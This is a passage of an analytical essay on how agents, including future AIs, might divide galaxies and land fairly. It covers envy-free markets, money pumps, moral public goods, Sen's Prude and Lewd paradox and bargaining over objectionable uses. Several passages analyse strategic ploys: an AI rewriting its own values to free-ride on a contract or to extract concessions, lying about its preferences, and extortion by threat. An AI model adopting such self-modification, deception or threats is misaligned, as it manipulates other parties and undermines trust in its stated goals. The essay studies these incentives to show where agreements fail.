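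Efficiency is a weaker requirement when an agent trades only if every part of its values favors the trade. Suppose a nearby galaxy is worth 1.5 distant ones according to one part of A's values and 4 according to another, while B values it at 3. A will give up a nearby galaxy only for at least 4 distant ones, but B will give at most 3. A will take a nearby galaxy only in exchange for at most 1.5 distant ones, but B wants at least 3. So the two agents can't trade, and any division that gives both of them some of each kind is already efficient. If A settled on either 1.5 or 4, both agents could gain by trading. In general, a division of two resources in which everyone holds some of both is efficient exactly when the agents' ranges of acceptable exchange rates overlap. Bade and Segal-Halevi credit a more general version of this result to Fon and Otani's *Classical welfare theorems with non-transitive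 and non-complete preferences* (1979).

An equilibrium is always efficient in the weak sense that no other division is better for everyone, even if preferences have gaps and cycles. In a division that was better for everyone, each agent's bundle would cost more than its budget, so together the bundles would cost more than all the resources. Ruling out changes that help some agents and leave others no worse off is harder. The usual proof relies on the claim that a bundle as good as an agent's own can't be cheaper, because the agent could then spend the difference on something better than both. That step requires transitivity. *Remarks on the first welfare theorem with nonordered preferences* (1985) gives an example where it fails and shows that a stronger condition on mixtures can replace transitivity.

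An agent with gaps in its preferences may also trade away half of everything for a bundle that it can't rank against what it gave up. Bade and Segal-Halevi describe two couples in which the husband decides what to buy, and both wives end up with bundles they like less than an equal split. Neither couple collectively prefers the equal split, so neither is worse off according to its incomplete preferences. To prevent this, each family can judge a bundle by the member who gains least from it compared with an equal split. If all members prefer mixtures to extremes and always want more of something, an equilibrium exists in which no member does worse than under an equal split. The division is also efficient and weakly envy-free. An agent with gaps could apply the same rule to its conflicting values, but it would need a numerical scale for each value to compare their gains.

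A stronger form of envy-freeness requires that no member of a family prefers another family's bundle. Two families can always achieve this together with efficiency if every member's preferences satisfy the condition on mixtures. There is an efficient division in which everyone likes their family's bundle at least as much as an equal split. If someone preferred the other family's bundle, they would also prefer a half-and-half mixture of the two bundles to their own, but that mixture is the equal split, which they don't prefer.

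With three families, the strong form can conflict with efficiency, and even when it doesn't, equal budgets may not produce it. Suppose one family cares only about charity, another only about modern art, and the third has members of both kinds. To prevent all envy, the third family must spend at least as much on charity as the first and at least as much on art as the second, so it needs a bigger budget. In a milder numerical example from the same paper, the divided family's bundle costs about 6% more than the others'. A rule that gave agents bigger budgets for their internal conflicts would give every agent a reason to claim to have them, so the weak form seems a safer basis for a treaty.

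### Unequal budgets

If the agents agree on a 60:40 division instead of an equal one, the mediator can give one agent 120 tokens and the other 80. The first line of the envy proof then fails for the poorer agent, because it may not be able to afford the other's bundle. If both agents have the same tastes, the poorer one will envy the richer one. But each agent can still afford its agreed fraction of every resource, so it won't end up with a bundle it likes less than that fraction.

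When tastes differ, the budgets may matter little. If A has 120 tokens and B has 80, A still buys the 10 nearby galaxies, now at 12 tokens each, and B still buys the 20 distant ones, at 4 each. A starts to buy distant galaxies only when its budget is more than twice B's. If A has 150 tokens and B has 50, A gets all the nearby galaxies and 5 distant ones. B still gets three quarters of the galaxies it prefers with a quarter of the tokens, and it doesn't envy A.

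### Nearby and distant galaxies

The online essay *Stratified Utopia* (2025) applies this idea to the long-term future. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, from "exotic" ones, such as maximizing total wellbeing. Mundane values mostly concern what happens near Earth and soon, and limited resources can satisfy them. Exotic values treat all places and times alike, and more resources always help fulfill them. So the nearby resources could go to mundane values and the distant galaxies to exotic ones, and each set of values could be 99% satisfied.

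In the essay's worked example, mundane values assign 100 points to all the nearby resources and 1 to all the distant ones, and exotic values do the reverse. An equal split of both kinds gives each side 50.5 points. If each side then trades away the half it values less, both get 100 out of a possible 101. With equal budgets, one side would spend all its tokens near Earth and the other would spend the same amount on everything else. The resulting division would be envy-free even though one side got nearly all the stars.

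The author thinks that some such arrangement will come about only if four things are true, and puts a probability on each:

- Resources go to the values that care about them most (75%).
- When the division happens, mundane and exotic values have most of the influence, in comparable amounts (50%).
- The two kinds of values still want different resources at that point (45%).
- The division lasts (30%).

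Multiplying these gives about 5%. The author calls this reasonable but could easily be persuaded to change it.

The essay also lists ways each premise could fail. One set of values might dominate, or AIs that want paperclips might bid up the price of the stars. People with mundane goals might tell their AIs to make as much money as possible, which would send those AIs after distant galaxies too. Contracts might not bind anyone in the far future. The low estimate for the arrangement lasting seems right, because the side that sells the distant galaxies gives up most of the resources it could have used to defend what it keeps.

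One commenter objected that the author had started from an attractive future and worked back to arguments for it, and the author agreed that this was fair. The commenter also thought a war over values would end with one winner taking everything, whereas the author expects even war to leave each side with the resources it cares about most. Fearon's model partly supports the commenter, because the larger state in it can end up with nearly everything.

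The reader's main objection was that some people's utopias are intolerable to others. Someone who sees wild nature as a mass of suffering can't compromise with someone for whom living in an AI-managed world would be a kind of torture. The author replied that people with the first view usually care about suffering everywhere, so they would care more about the distant galaxies. But the author had no good answer for an agent that cares only about suffering on Earth. The author also raised the hard case of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people want a new Jewish temple and others want to keep the mosque. Equal budgets don't help in either case, because both sides want to control the same place.

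### When trade gains little

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is optimistic about trades like this one. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to maximize total wellbeing, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy they can reach. Both would get a future close to the best they could imagine. Very capable AI could also make such deals easier by finding them and enforcing the contracts.

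Two sides gain much less from trade if both have values that are linear in resources, so that a second galaxy is worth as much as the first, and if neither cares where or when it gets them. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer with such values have no reason to swap galaxies if both can turn a galaxy into their product equally well. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that more people will come to have such values. People may adopt them on reflection, and once they are rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants, they may care most about whatever they can always use more of.

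Such agents can still gain from goods that serve two views at once, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call *hybrid goods*. Suppose one side wants bliss and the other wants wisdom. A unit of matter can produce 1 unit of either in a specialised society, or 0.9 units of each in a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If each side uses its half of the matter for its own aim, each gets 0.5 units per unit of total matter. If they use all of it for the mixed society, each gets 0.9. A hybrid is worth building here whenever it gives each side more than half of what a society specialised in that side's aim would.

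A market in galaxies won't produce this result by itself, because each side would benefit from what the other builds in its share. The two sides need a contract about how to use their shares, like the earlier agreement to spend a whole budget on malaria nets. A merged agent would build the hybrid without a contract, so merging still has an advantage. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that good hybrids are common among linear views. If each view's best use of a resource is very specific, a compromise may do badly on both. People whose views look alike can even have less to trade than people whose views differ. For example, two people who want to worship different gods compete for the same temples, while either could trade with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

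If values are additive and two such agents each start with half of everything, neither trade nor merging can more than double what each has, because each already has half of the most it could ever get. The swap in *Stratified Utopia* nearly reaches this limit, raising each side's score by a factor of 1.98. In the example with 30 galaxies, the factors are 1.33 for A and 1.6 for B. An agent that starts with 40% can gain by a factor of at most 2.5, and one that starts with 60% by at most 1.67. The limit rises with the number of owners, so it matters much less when a million of them each hold a small share.

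The ceiling is lower if each extra unit of a resource matters less than the last. An agent that values a share at the square root of its size gets 71% of its maximum from half, so it can improve on that by a factor of at most 1.41. An agent like Dai's, which needs 60% of the universe and gets nothing from half, has no ceiling.

An AI with linear values that refuses to merge therefore gives up at most half of what it could have had, even if it never trades. It may think this loss is acceptable if it can keep its own goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave aside agents whose values don't fit on a numerical scale, though they think most people today are probably like that. "Twice as good" means nothing to those agents, so they can judge a trade only by whether they prefer it to what they have.

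### Trading an agent out of its share

Trade also creates a risk for incoherent agents. If an agent's preferences are cyclic, a rival may be able to use a money pump to take its share a little at a time. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They start with A, swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a small sum to get A back.

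Such preferences can arise innocently. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and takes the smaller amount in both cases. But the drinker can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can lead to a similar loss. An agent that owns a coral reef might swap it for a library because it has no preference between them. For the same reason, it might then swap the library for the same reef with fewer fish, which is worse than what it started with.

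Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the agent's preferences never required it to make these swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. After it gives up the original reef for the library, it refuses the poorer reef and keeps the library. This violates none of its preferences, since it doesn't prefer the poorer reef to the library.

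Thornley shows that this is true in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. If every later option were going to be worse than something it had to turn down, it would foresee this and not start trading. An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming may still end up with something worse than an option it turned down, but Thornley would blame its lack of information, not the gaps.

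The policy doesn't prevent every loss that might worry an agent with gaps in its preferences. The agent that can't rank the reef with 85 hectares of land against the library with 15 could swap the first for the second without breaking it, and its rival would gain 70 hectares. A stricter rule would protect the agent better by allowing a swap only if it prefers the new bundle to the old one. If its preferences are transitive, any series of swaps would then leave it with a bundle it prefers to the one it started with, though it would miss some trades it might have been glad of.

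The stricter rule doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences, because it prefers each new bundle to the last. Such an agent has to remember its history and accept only bundles that it prefers to everything it has given up. In Gustafsson's example, it would swap A for C but then refuse to swap C for B, because it prefers A to B. This protects its share, but the agent has to refuse a swap it wants. Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that the real defect of cyclic preferences is that the agent always prefers another option to the one it has, and that exploitation is only a symptom. A market with divisible goods can sometimes solve this too, since a mixture may be unbeaten even when none of the pure options is.

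Competition between traders can also protect an agent. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with, even though consumers may choose inconsistently over time and may be wrong about what they will do later. If one trader tried to profit from a consumer's inconsistency, others would offer better terms. Yariv and Laibson's 2004 version of the paper adds that when trading has costs, such losses are plausible only if people are wrong about what they will do later.

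Laibson and Yariv accept that a monopolist could exploit consumers with incoherent preferences, and two AIs dividing a universe have no competitors to prevent this. A single round of trade at fixed prices avoids most of the danger. Bundles swapped at those prices cost the same, so an agent can repeat its cycle of trades any number of times and still hold a bundle worth its whole budget. The rival profits only if it can charge extra for one of the steps. An agent that doesn't trust its own preferences could therefore agree to one round through the mediator and bind itself to refuse all later offers, though it could then no longer trade if its needs changed.

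## A good that every owner values: a million owners with a galaxy each

Trade helps when one agent wants to control something more than its owner does, but not when an agent would be glad to see a galaxy used in a certain way, whoever owns it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay by William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, argues that owners who each look after their own share can miss gains far larger than a doubling, which is the most that two equals can gain by trading.

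A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A *moral public good* is one that people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, even if it does nothing for them personally. The AI researcher Paul Christiano coined the term in 2020. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help the poor as long as everyone else did.

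### A thousandfold gain

Suppose a million people own one distant galaxy each. Owners can put their galaxies to private use, filling them with simulations of themselves that nobody else values, or to common use, filling them with something everyone values, such as civilizations of happy people. Each owner values a galaxy in private use a thousand times as much as a galaxy in common use. Their values are linear, and they don't care where the common use happens or who provides it.

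Suppose a galaxy is worth 1 to its owner in private use and 0.001 to every owner in common use. If the owners act alone, each chooses private use and gets 1. If they all switch to common use, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Every owner is then a thousand times better off by its own measure, even though it has given up the use of its galaxy that it values most.

More generally, suppose N owners each value private use r times as much as common use. Each gets 1 if all act alone and N/r if all switch to common use, so they are all better off switching when N is greater than r. The result still holds if people have ordinary needs to meet first. In Forethought's fuller model, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, and each values private luxuries 5 billion times as much as the common good. Acting alone, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs and $96 trillion on luxuries. If they coordinate,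 they spend $1 trillion on basic needs and $99 trillion on the common good.

Two owners both gain from switching their galaxies to common use only if r is below 2. If r is 1.5, each gets 1 from private use and 1.33 if both switch, but if r is 3, switching leaves each with 0.67. Splitting the contribution unequally doesn't help when r is above 2. If the two owners together put C galaxies into common use, each values the result as much as C/r galaxies in its own private use. The two benefits then add up to less than C, so at least one owner must lose.

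A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI would therefore need some third product that each values more than half as much as its own product. A hybrid good, such as the blissful and wise society, has to meet the same condition.

### Nobody envies anybody

The usual tests of fairness don't detect the loss, because both outcomes are envy-free and proportional. When all owners act alone, none would prefer another's share, since the galaxies are alike and each owner places no value on another's simulations. When all have switched, every galaxy contains the same thing. Both outcomes are proportional because an owner of all million galaxies could get at most 1,000,000 from them, and each owner gets at least a millionth of that.

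*Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey by the economist William Thomson, gives the general reason. Everyone has the same amount of a public good, so two agents' bundles can differ only in what they keep for themselves. With one private good and one public good, a division is envy-free exactly when everyone keeps the same amount of the private good, whatever their preferences. The division is therefore envy-free if all million owners keep their whole galaxies, and also if they all give them up. If a single owner free-rode by keeping its galaxy while the rest gave theirs up, the others would envy it.

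The loss does count as an inefficiency, because every owner would gain if they all switched. Thomson also describes a stricter test by Hervé Moulin, under which no group should be able to do better by leaving with its equal share of the resources. A group of 1,001 owners could do better, because they would get 1.001 each by switching together.

### Why each owner holds back

The table shows what one owner gets in four situations.

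| | All others keep their galaxies | All others switch |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its galaxy | 1 | 1,000.999 |
| It switches | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Whatever the others do, the owner gains 0.999 by keeping its galaxy for private use. If every owner reasons this way, each gets 1.

Governments deal with this problem by making everyone pay. Christiano (2020, *Moral public goods*) imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, where the nobles have 90% of the income. Each noble cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together. A coin does roughly 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant. Giving the coin away is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to the noble as keeping it, so no noble would give voluntarily. But if a tax takes one coin from each of the thousand nobles and gives it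 to the peasants, every noble gains about ten times what they lose, so they would all vote for it.

An equal tax on equal holdings also keeps the division envy-free, because every owner has the same amount left. But some owners would pay for goods they don't value, and a minority might never get the goods it values. The tax also needs an authority strong enough to collect from the owners of galaxies, and agents may have chosen division to avoid having such an authority. Forethought still thinks taxation is the best approach, and sees this as a reason to keep one government or a fairly small number of them.

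Social norms can also make people contribute, through praise and disapproval. Forethought thinks this works best in communities of at most hundreds or thousands of people. With r at 1,000, a community of that size would gain little or nothing by switching. Norms are also hard to renegotiate when they set contributions too high or too low.

### Contracts and their holes

The three authors were at first optimistic about voluntary contracts, since advanced AI could make promises binding and negotiation easy. They now doubt that contracts can work. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn owner in a million can block it. If 90% of signatures are enough, each owner can decline to sign and hope that enough others will.

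Forethought modelled a 90% contract under which each signer contributes one unit of resources. With 1,000 people and r at 100, the contract takes effect about 33% of the time. With 100 million people, it takes effect 99% of the time when r is 1,000, but well under 1% of the time when r is 100,000, even though each signer would then get 900 units of value for the one it contributed.

Signing benefits an owner only if the contract would otherwise fall exactly one signature short. Among 100 million people, the chance of that is at best about 1 in 7,500, which is too low for a prize of 900 to make signing worthwhile. Among a million, it can reach about 1 in 750. The same equations give the original million owners roughly an 80% chance of success, so contracts look better in that example than Forethought's general pessimism suggests. But the model assumes that all owners sign with the same finely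 balanced probability. If they expect almost nobody to sign, they have no reason to sign either.

The difficulty remains even with perfect enforcement, because agents can decline to negotiate. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, assumed that enforcing agreements costs nothing but let agents decide beforehand whether to take part. The outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs could prevent the efficient one.

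*Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2009) gives an example with two agents who have 3 and 4 units of resources. If both join a scheme that charges each according to how much it values the public good, they pay 2 and 3 units and get 5 units of the good. If the first agent stays out, the second still buys 3 units, and the first prefers this because it keeps its 2 units and still gets most of the good. The second would also rather stay out if the first joined. With more agents, one agent's absence matters even less. Saijo and Yamato prove that, under mild conditions, no scheme can give every agent a reason to join in all cases.

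Two owners with linear values and r between 1 and 2 avoid this problem. Neither would provide the common use alone, so each knows that refusing ends the deal, and a contract that requires both signatures is enough. This fits a pattern that Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) describe, in which efficient agreements can be stable when a public good is all-or-nothing, but full participation can break down when agents can buy any amount. Two agents can therefore write the contract easily, though they will seldom share a good worth buying. A million agents could gain enormously from a contract but will struggle to get enough signatures.

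People do better in experiments than the theory predicts. When Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's game, voluntary participation did less damage than expected, particularly in larger groups. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, let players make repeated offers of the form "I will contribute x if the total is y". When players had complete information, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient. Forethought looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, but thinks that one might work. However, both experiments were laboratory games played by people, and AIs can free-ride in a way that people can't.

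An AI that expects such a contract could rewrite itself to stop caring about the common use. The organizer would then leave it out, since it would refuse to contribute, and the others would provide what it originally wanted. Every owner has this incentive, so all might rewrite themselves and end up with no deal. The organizer could commit to requiring a signature from everyone who ever valued the common use. An owner that rewrote itself would then only prevent the deal, but it might do so before the organizer commits.

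Owners that reason alike might not need a contract. In *evidential cooperation*, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. An owner loses 0.999 by switching and gains 0.001 for every other owner that switches. It should therefore switch if doing so raises its estimate of each other owner's chance of switching by at least about 0.1 percentage points, since it would then expect about a thousand more of the million owners to switch. But an agent that counts only what its choice causes would still keep its galaxy.

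### What the gain depends on

Many owners have to value the same thing to have something to fund together, though owners with identical values don't need a deal. Smaller groups may also prefer something narrower. Forethought gives the example of a world of 10 billion people where a nationalist values a private good at 1, a national good at 0.01 and a universal good at 0.0001. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists multiplies the value of the nationalist's contribution by 10 million, while cooperating with everyone multiplies it by only a million. One group's common good, such as harsh punishment, may also be a harm to owners outside the group.

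The thousandfold figure also depends on linear values. The three authors support this assumption with the earlier argument that rich people run out of ordinary wants, and also argue that each owner's contribution is tiny compared with all the good in the universe. But two months later, in Forethought's *The Saturation View*, MacAskill proposed a theory under which each near-duplicate of an experience adds less value than the last, up to a limit. The millionth galaxy of similar happy civilizations would then add less than the first, so the owners would have to vary what they build. AI owners may not have linear values either, if developers follow Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) and train AIs to value each extra unit of resources less.

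The argument can survive diminishing returns. If people value both goods at, say, the square root of the amount, coordinated owners still devote more to the common good than a single owner of everything would. The single owner devotes more than many uncoordinated owners, because extra private spending is worth less to someone who already has so much. But a sharp limit on private wants can make the single owner contribute more than even coordinated owners. Suppose nobody has any private use for a second galaxy, and r is more than a million. One owner of a million galaxies would keep one and devote 999,999 to the common good, while a million owners with one galaxy each would keep them all and contribute nothing, even if they could make contracts.

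Coordination also makes no difference to agents that spend a fixed fraction of their resources on the common good. Forethought notes that people today behave much like this, rarely giving a larger share of their income when they learn that charities are more effective than they thought. An incoherent agent might do the same if it settled its inner conflicts by giving each of its values a fixed budget.

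### Joining with incoherent values

An owner can decide whether to join without knowing its own r, because it only has to compare its galaxy in private use with a million galaxies in common use. A large number of partners can help an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers its own galaxy to 100 galaxies in common use, prefers 100,000 in common use to its own, and can't compare its own galaxy with amounts in between. It couldn't decide whether to join a group of 5,000, but it would join a group of a million. Offers like those in Oechssler and colleagues' experiment suit this agent, because it can name a total high enough that it is sure it wants to join.

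An agent that can't rank its library against any number of reefs can't tell whether a deal that trades one for the other is worth signing. If it stays out and the others go ahead, it keeps its library and gets the reefs too, so it free-rides without meaning to. If the contract requires every agent to sign, the deal fails without it. An agent with cyclic preferences may sign and then want to leave, so the others should ask it to hand over its galaxy at once rather than promise to do so later.

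Owners who hand galaxies to a joint fund partially merge their resources. One manager uses everything in the fund to pursue a single goal, much as Dai's third AI would, but the owners keep their own goals and whatever they haven't contributed. With linear values, the outcome is the same as in a full merger. A successor that gave all million utility functions equal weight would value a galaxy at 1 in private use and 1,000 in common use, so it too would choose common use everywhere. The fund reaches this outcome without adding up anyone's utilities, because every owner already has the fund's goal.

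If the owners agree to fund something but rank the candidates differently, they face the same problem as agents designing a merged successor. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) suggests a common scale for two agents that must choose one policy. Each agent scores a proposal by the probability that a policy picked by chance would be worse for that agent. If there are ten equally likely uses of the fund, an agent's third favourite scores 70%, because seven uses are worse. The agents can compare these percentages without comparing how strongly they want anything. An agent with gaps in its ranking might know only that four of the ten uses are worse and two are better, so the score could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

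## An agent that objects to what another does in its share

Owners can lose a great deal when they fail to fund something they all value, or when one of them hates what another does on its own land. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen identified the basic difficulty in the second case with a story about two people and an indecent book.

### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) imagines two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries had banned as obscene. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy Prude having to read it even more.

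| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

What a person reads seems to be that person's own business. So Prude should decide whether he or nobody reads the book, and he chooses nobody. Lewd should decide whether he or nobody reads it, and he chooses to read it. Lewd therefore ends up reading the book, although both men would rather Prude read it.

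These judgments form a cycle. Lewd's right puts Lewd reading above nobody reading. Prude's right puts nobody reading above Prude reading. Their shared preference puts Prude reading above Lewd reading. Both men have complete and transitive rankings, so a pair can be incoherent even when each member is coherent.

Sen proved that the problem is general. No rule can simultaneously work for every possible set of individual rankings, respect any preference that everyone shares, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung later extended the theorem to people who describe the same events differently. Two AIs built by different developers might well describe events differently.

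The conflict arises because each man's decision matters so much to the other. When Lewd picks up the book, Prude goes from his first choice to his last. When Prude puts it down, the same happens to Lewd.

Two agents that divide a territory can end up in the same position. Suppose A sees wild nature as a mass of suffering animals, and B loves it. B wants one wilderness to exist, and would rather have it on A's land than give up any of its own. A wants no wilderness, but if there has to be one, A would rather have it on its own land, where it can treat the sick animals and feed the hungry ones. If each agent decides what happens on its own land, A keeps no wilderness and B keeps one, even though both would prefer it to be on A's land.

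### Giving up a right

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen in 1974 that people can choose not to use their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, explains that Gibbard gives each person an *alienable* right over certain outcomes, meaning one they can give up. Such rights are compatible with respecting preferences that everyone shares. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. If Prude foresees this, he does better to give up his right and read the book himself. For the same reason, A does better to take the wilderness.

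Sen instead questioned the Pareto principle, the rule that a society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. In 1976 he concluded that it was unacceptable "as a universal rule", though he granted that a community can't lightly reject what all its members want (recounted in Chang, 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*). He also suggested that people may not want all their preferences to count. Lewd, for example, might like the idea of Prude reading the book but still think it's none of his business. Chang sides with Gibbard, arguing that alienable rights follow naturally from familiar liberal principles and let a society keep both its rights and the Pareto principle.

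Prude and Lewd could give up their rights by contract, with Prude promising to read the book and Lewd promising not to. But once Prude has finished it, Lewd may want to read it. Holbo (2009) discussed the case in *Lewd and Prude*, a post on a philosophy blog. One commenter pointed out that the state would have to punish Lewd for reading a novel if it enforced the contract. The commenter argued that a liberal state should refuse to enforce some voluntary contracts. Another thought the story made sense only as an agreement between friends. Holbo saw no conflict with liberalism, which has always allowed people to make foolish contracts, and thought the state could still rule out extreme ones, such as selling oneself into slavery.

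Two AIs may have no state to enforce their contracts, but the agreement about the wilderness is partly self-enforcing. If A cleared the wilderness from its land, B would start a new one, and A would be worse off than if it had kept its word. This deters A only if B can still find the animals to start again.

### An equal division that is worse than nothing

The losses can be much larger if B wants as much wilderness as possible. Suppose there are 100 identical units of land. A values each unit it owns at 1 and loses 3 for every unit that B turns into wilderness. B values a unit of wilderness at 1 and a unit of gardens, which have no wild animals, at 0.8.

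If they divide the land equally, B turns its whole share into wilderness. A gains 50 from its own land and loses 150 because of B's, so its total is −100, which is worse for A than if neither the land nor B existed.

The division is still envy-free in the ordinary sense. Each agent has 50 identical units of land, so neither prefers the other's share. A objects to what B does with B's share, but the envy test compares only the land.

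Both agents gain if B gives up the wilderness in return for a larger share.

| Arrangement | A's land | B's land | Wilderness | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal division, no agreement | 50 | 50 | 50 | −100 | 50 |
| B plants gardens in return for 20 more units | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 56 |
| Equal division with wilderness banned | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 40 |

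B accepts any offer of more than 62.5 units, because 62.5 units of gardens are worth 50 to it. A would even give up all its land, since that would leave it with 0 instead of −100. Any division that gives B more than 62.5 units is therefore better for both agents. But one such division, 30:70, fails the ordinary envy test because A would rather have 70 units than 30, while the arrangement that leaves A with −100 passes.

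If B cares less for gardens, the agents may have to settle for less wilderness instead of none. Suppose a unit of gardens is worth only 0.4 to B. Even 100 units would be worth only 40 to it, so it would never give up wilderness completely. But A could hand over all its land on condition that B keeps only 20 units wild. B would get 52, and A would get −60. Both would be better off than without an agreement, although A would own nothing.

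### Why a market ignores the objection

Trade at equal budgets doesn't solve A's problem. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2009) studies markets in which people care about what others have. Someone with separable values buys exactly what a selfish person with the same tastes would buy, even if they are envious or generous. If everyone's values are separable and everyone always wants more for themselves, the market has the same equilibria as a market of selfish people.

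A's values are separable because it prefers more land to less, however much wilderness B keeps. But this means A's purchases don't reflect the 150 it loses, and the market gives each agent 50 units, just as an equal division does. So agents with separable values can divide resources without discussing how anyone will use them, but the result isn't necessarily good.

This result assumes that nobody buys land to keep it from others. In a large market that would be pointless, because someone else would sell B another unit. With only two agents, every unit A buys is one that B can't turn into wilderness. This makes each unit worth four times as much to A as the land alone, so A has reason to pay more for it.

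A market in which everyone cares about what others get can do very badly. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe a "hateful society" of two people, each of whom subtracts twice the other's enjoyment from their own. If they share everything equally and each enjoys 10 units, each ends up with 10 − 20 = −10. Both would gain by destroying everything, which would leave them at 0. No division can leave both above 0, because each would have to enjoy more than twice as much as the other.

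Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that a less hateful society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing resources and then letting people trade. They assume that people's only concern about others is how well off they are, and that extra resources can always be shared so that everyone gains. The result doesn't help A, because A cares about what B does with its land, not about how well off B is. If A simply gave B another 20 units, B would turn them into wilderness too and A's total would fall to −180, so the gift has to come with conditions.

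A market can have an equilibrium even when people affect each other. Noguchi and Zame (2006), in *Competitive markets with externalities*, consider a large number of people along a river, each of whom pollutes the water for everyone downstream. They prove that such a market has an equilibrium, although people with the same tastes at the same spot may have to make different choices. Prices then balance supply and demand, but the people downstream can still be drinking dirty water. Their theorem requires complete and transitive preferences, while one by He and Yannelis allows gaps and cycles as well as preferences that depend on what others have.

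### Land in exchange for limits on its use

Making a deal with B requires harder judgments from A than dividing land. To cut and choose, A only has to compare two pieces of land. To judge B's offer, it has to compare whole arrangements: 30 units for itself with no wilderness anywhere, or 50 units for itself with 50 units of wilderness next door. A can do this without assigning numerical values to the arrangements, but gaps in its preferences may prevent a deal. Suppose A is sure that it would give up 10 units to get rid of the wilderness and sure that it wouldn't give up 40, but has no preference either way about amounts in between. B wants at least 12.5 extra units in return. If A accepts only offers that it is sure are better than no deal, it will reject every offer that B would accept.

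The agents also have to agree on what B is giving up. A garden full of insects might count as wilderness to A but not to B. They have to settle this before they sign, because afterwards B would gain from a narrow definition of wilderness and A from a wide one.

A must then be able to check what B does. A can easily see forests from above, but not simulated animals inside a computer, and an inspector who could find the animals might also learn B's plans and weaknesses. B could instead let a third party inspect its land, or rewrite itself to stop wanting wilderness. In each case, B loses some of the freedom that made division attractive.

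If an agent will give up resources to stop others from doing what it objects to, others have a reason to start wanting to do it. Suppose A objects to wilderness, and B originally values gardens at 1 per unit and wilderness at 0.9. B would plant gardens without being asked, and each agent would get 50 units. But if B rewrites itself to value wilderness at 1.25, it will honestly refuse to plant gardens for less than 62.5 units. If A agrees, B gains at least 12.5 by its original values, and A has given up those units to prevent wilderness that B would not have chosen before the rewrite.

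A could refuse to pay for any practice that B took up after a certain date, such as the day they learned of each other. A would then need reliable evidence of what B used to want, which may be harder to get than evidence of what is on B's land. Alternatively, A could commit to never paying. That removes B's reason to rewrite itself, but it leaves A with −100 if B has always loved wilderness.

Another option is to start with a rule that B may keep a wilderness only with A's permission. In the original example, equal shares and this ban give A a value of 50 and B a value of 40. B wouldn't trade for permission, because each unit of wilderness is worth only 0.2 more to B than a unit of gardens and lowers A's value by 3. The initial rights therefore determine which agent has to compensate the other to reach an agreement, and A is much better off under a ban. But the ban gives A a reason to lie.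 If A didn't care about wilderness at all, it could pretend to hate it and demand up to 10 units of land from B in exchange for permission, since 40 units of wilderness are worth as much to B as 50 units of gardens.

### Threats

An agent can also make threats without changing its values. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating a large number of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

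An agent can threaten to do something that would harm another agent much more than itself. The earlier B, which values gardens at 1 and wilderness at 0.9, could threaten to turn its 50 units into wilderness. Doing so would reduce the value of the outcome by 5 for B and by 150 for A. If A believes the threat and gives B 20 units, A ends up with 30 units and B with 70 units of gardens.

A reached the same arrangement by honest trade with a B that loved wilderness. A can't tell a trade from a threat by the terms alone, because the difference lies in what B would have done if A had not been there to make a deal with. A sincere B would have kept a wilderness and the extortionist would have planted gardens, but both have reasons to claim to be sincere.

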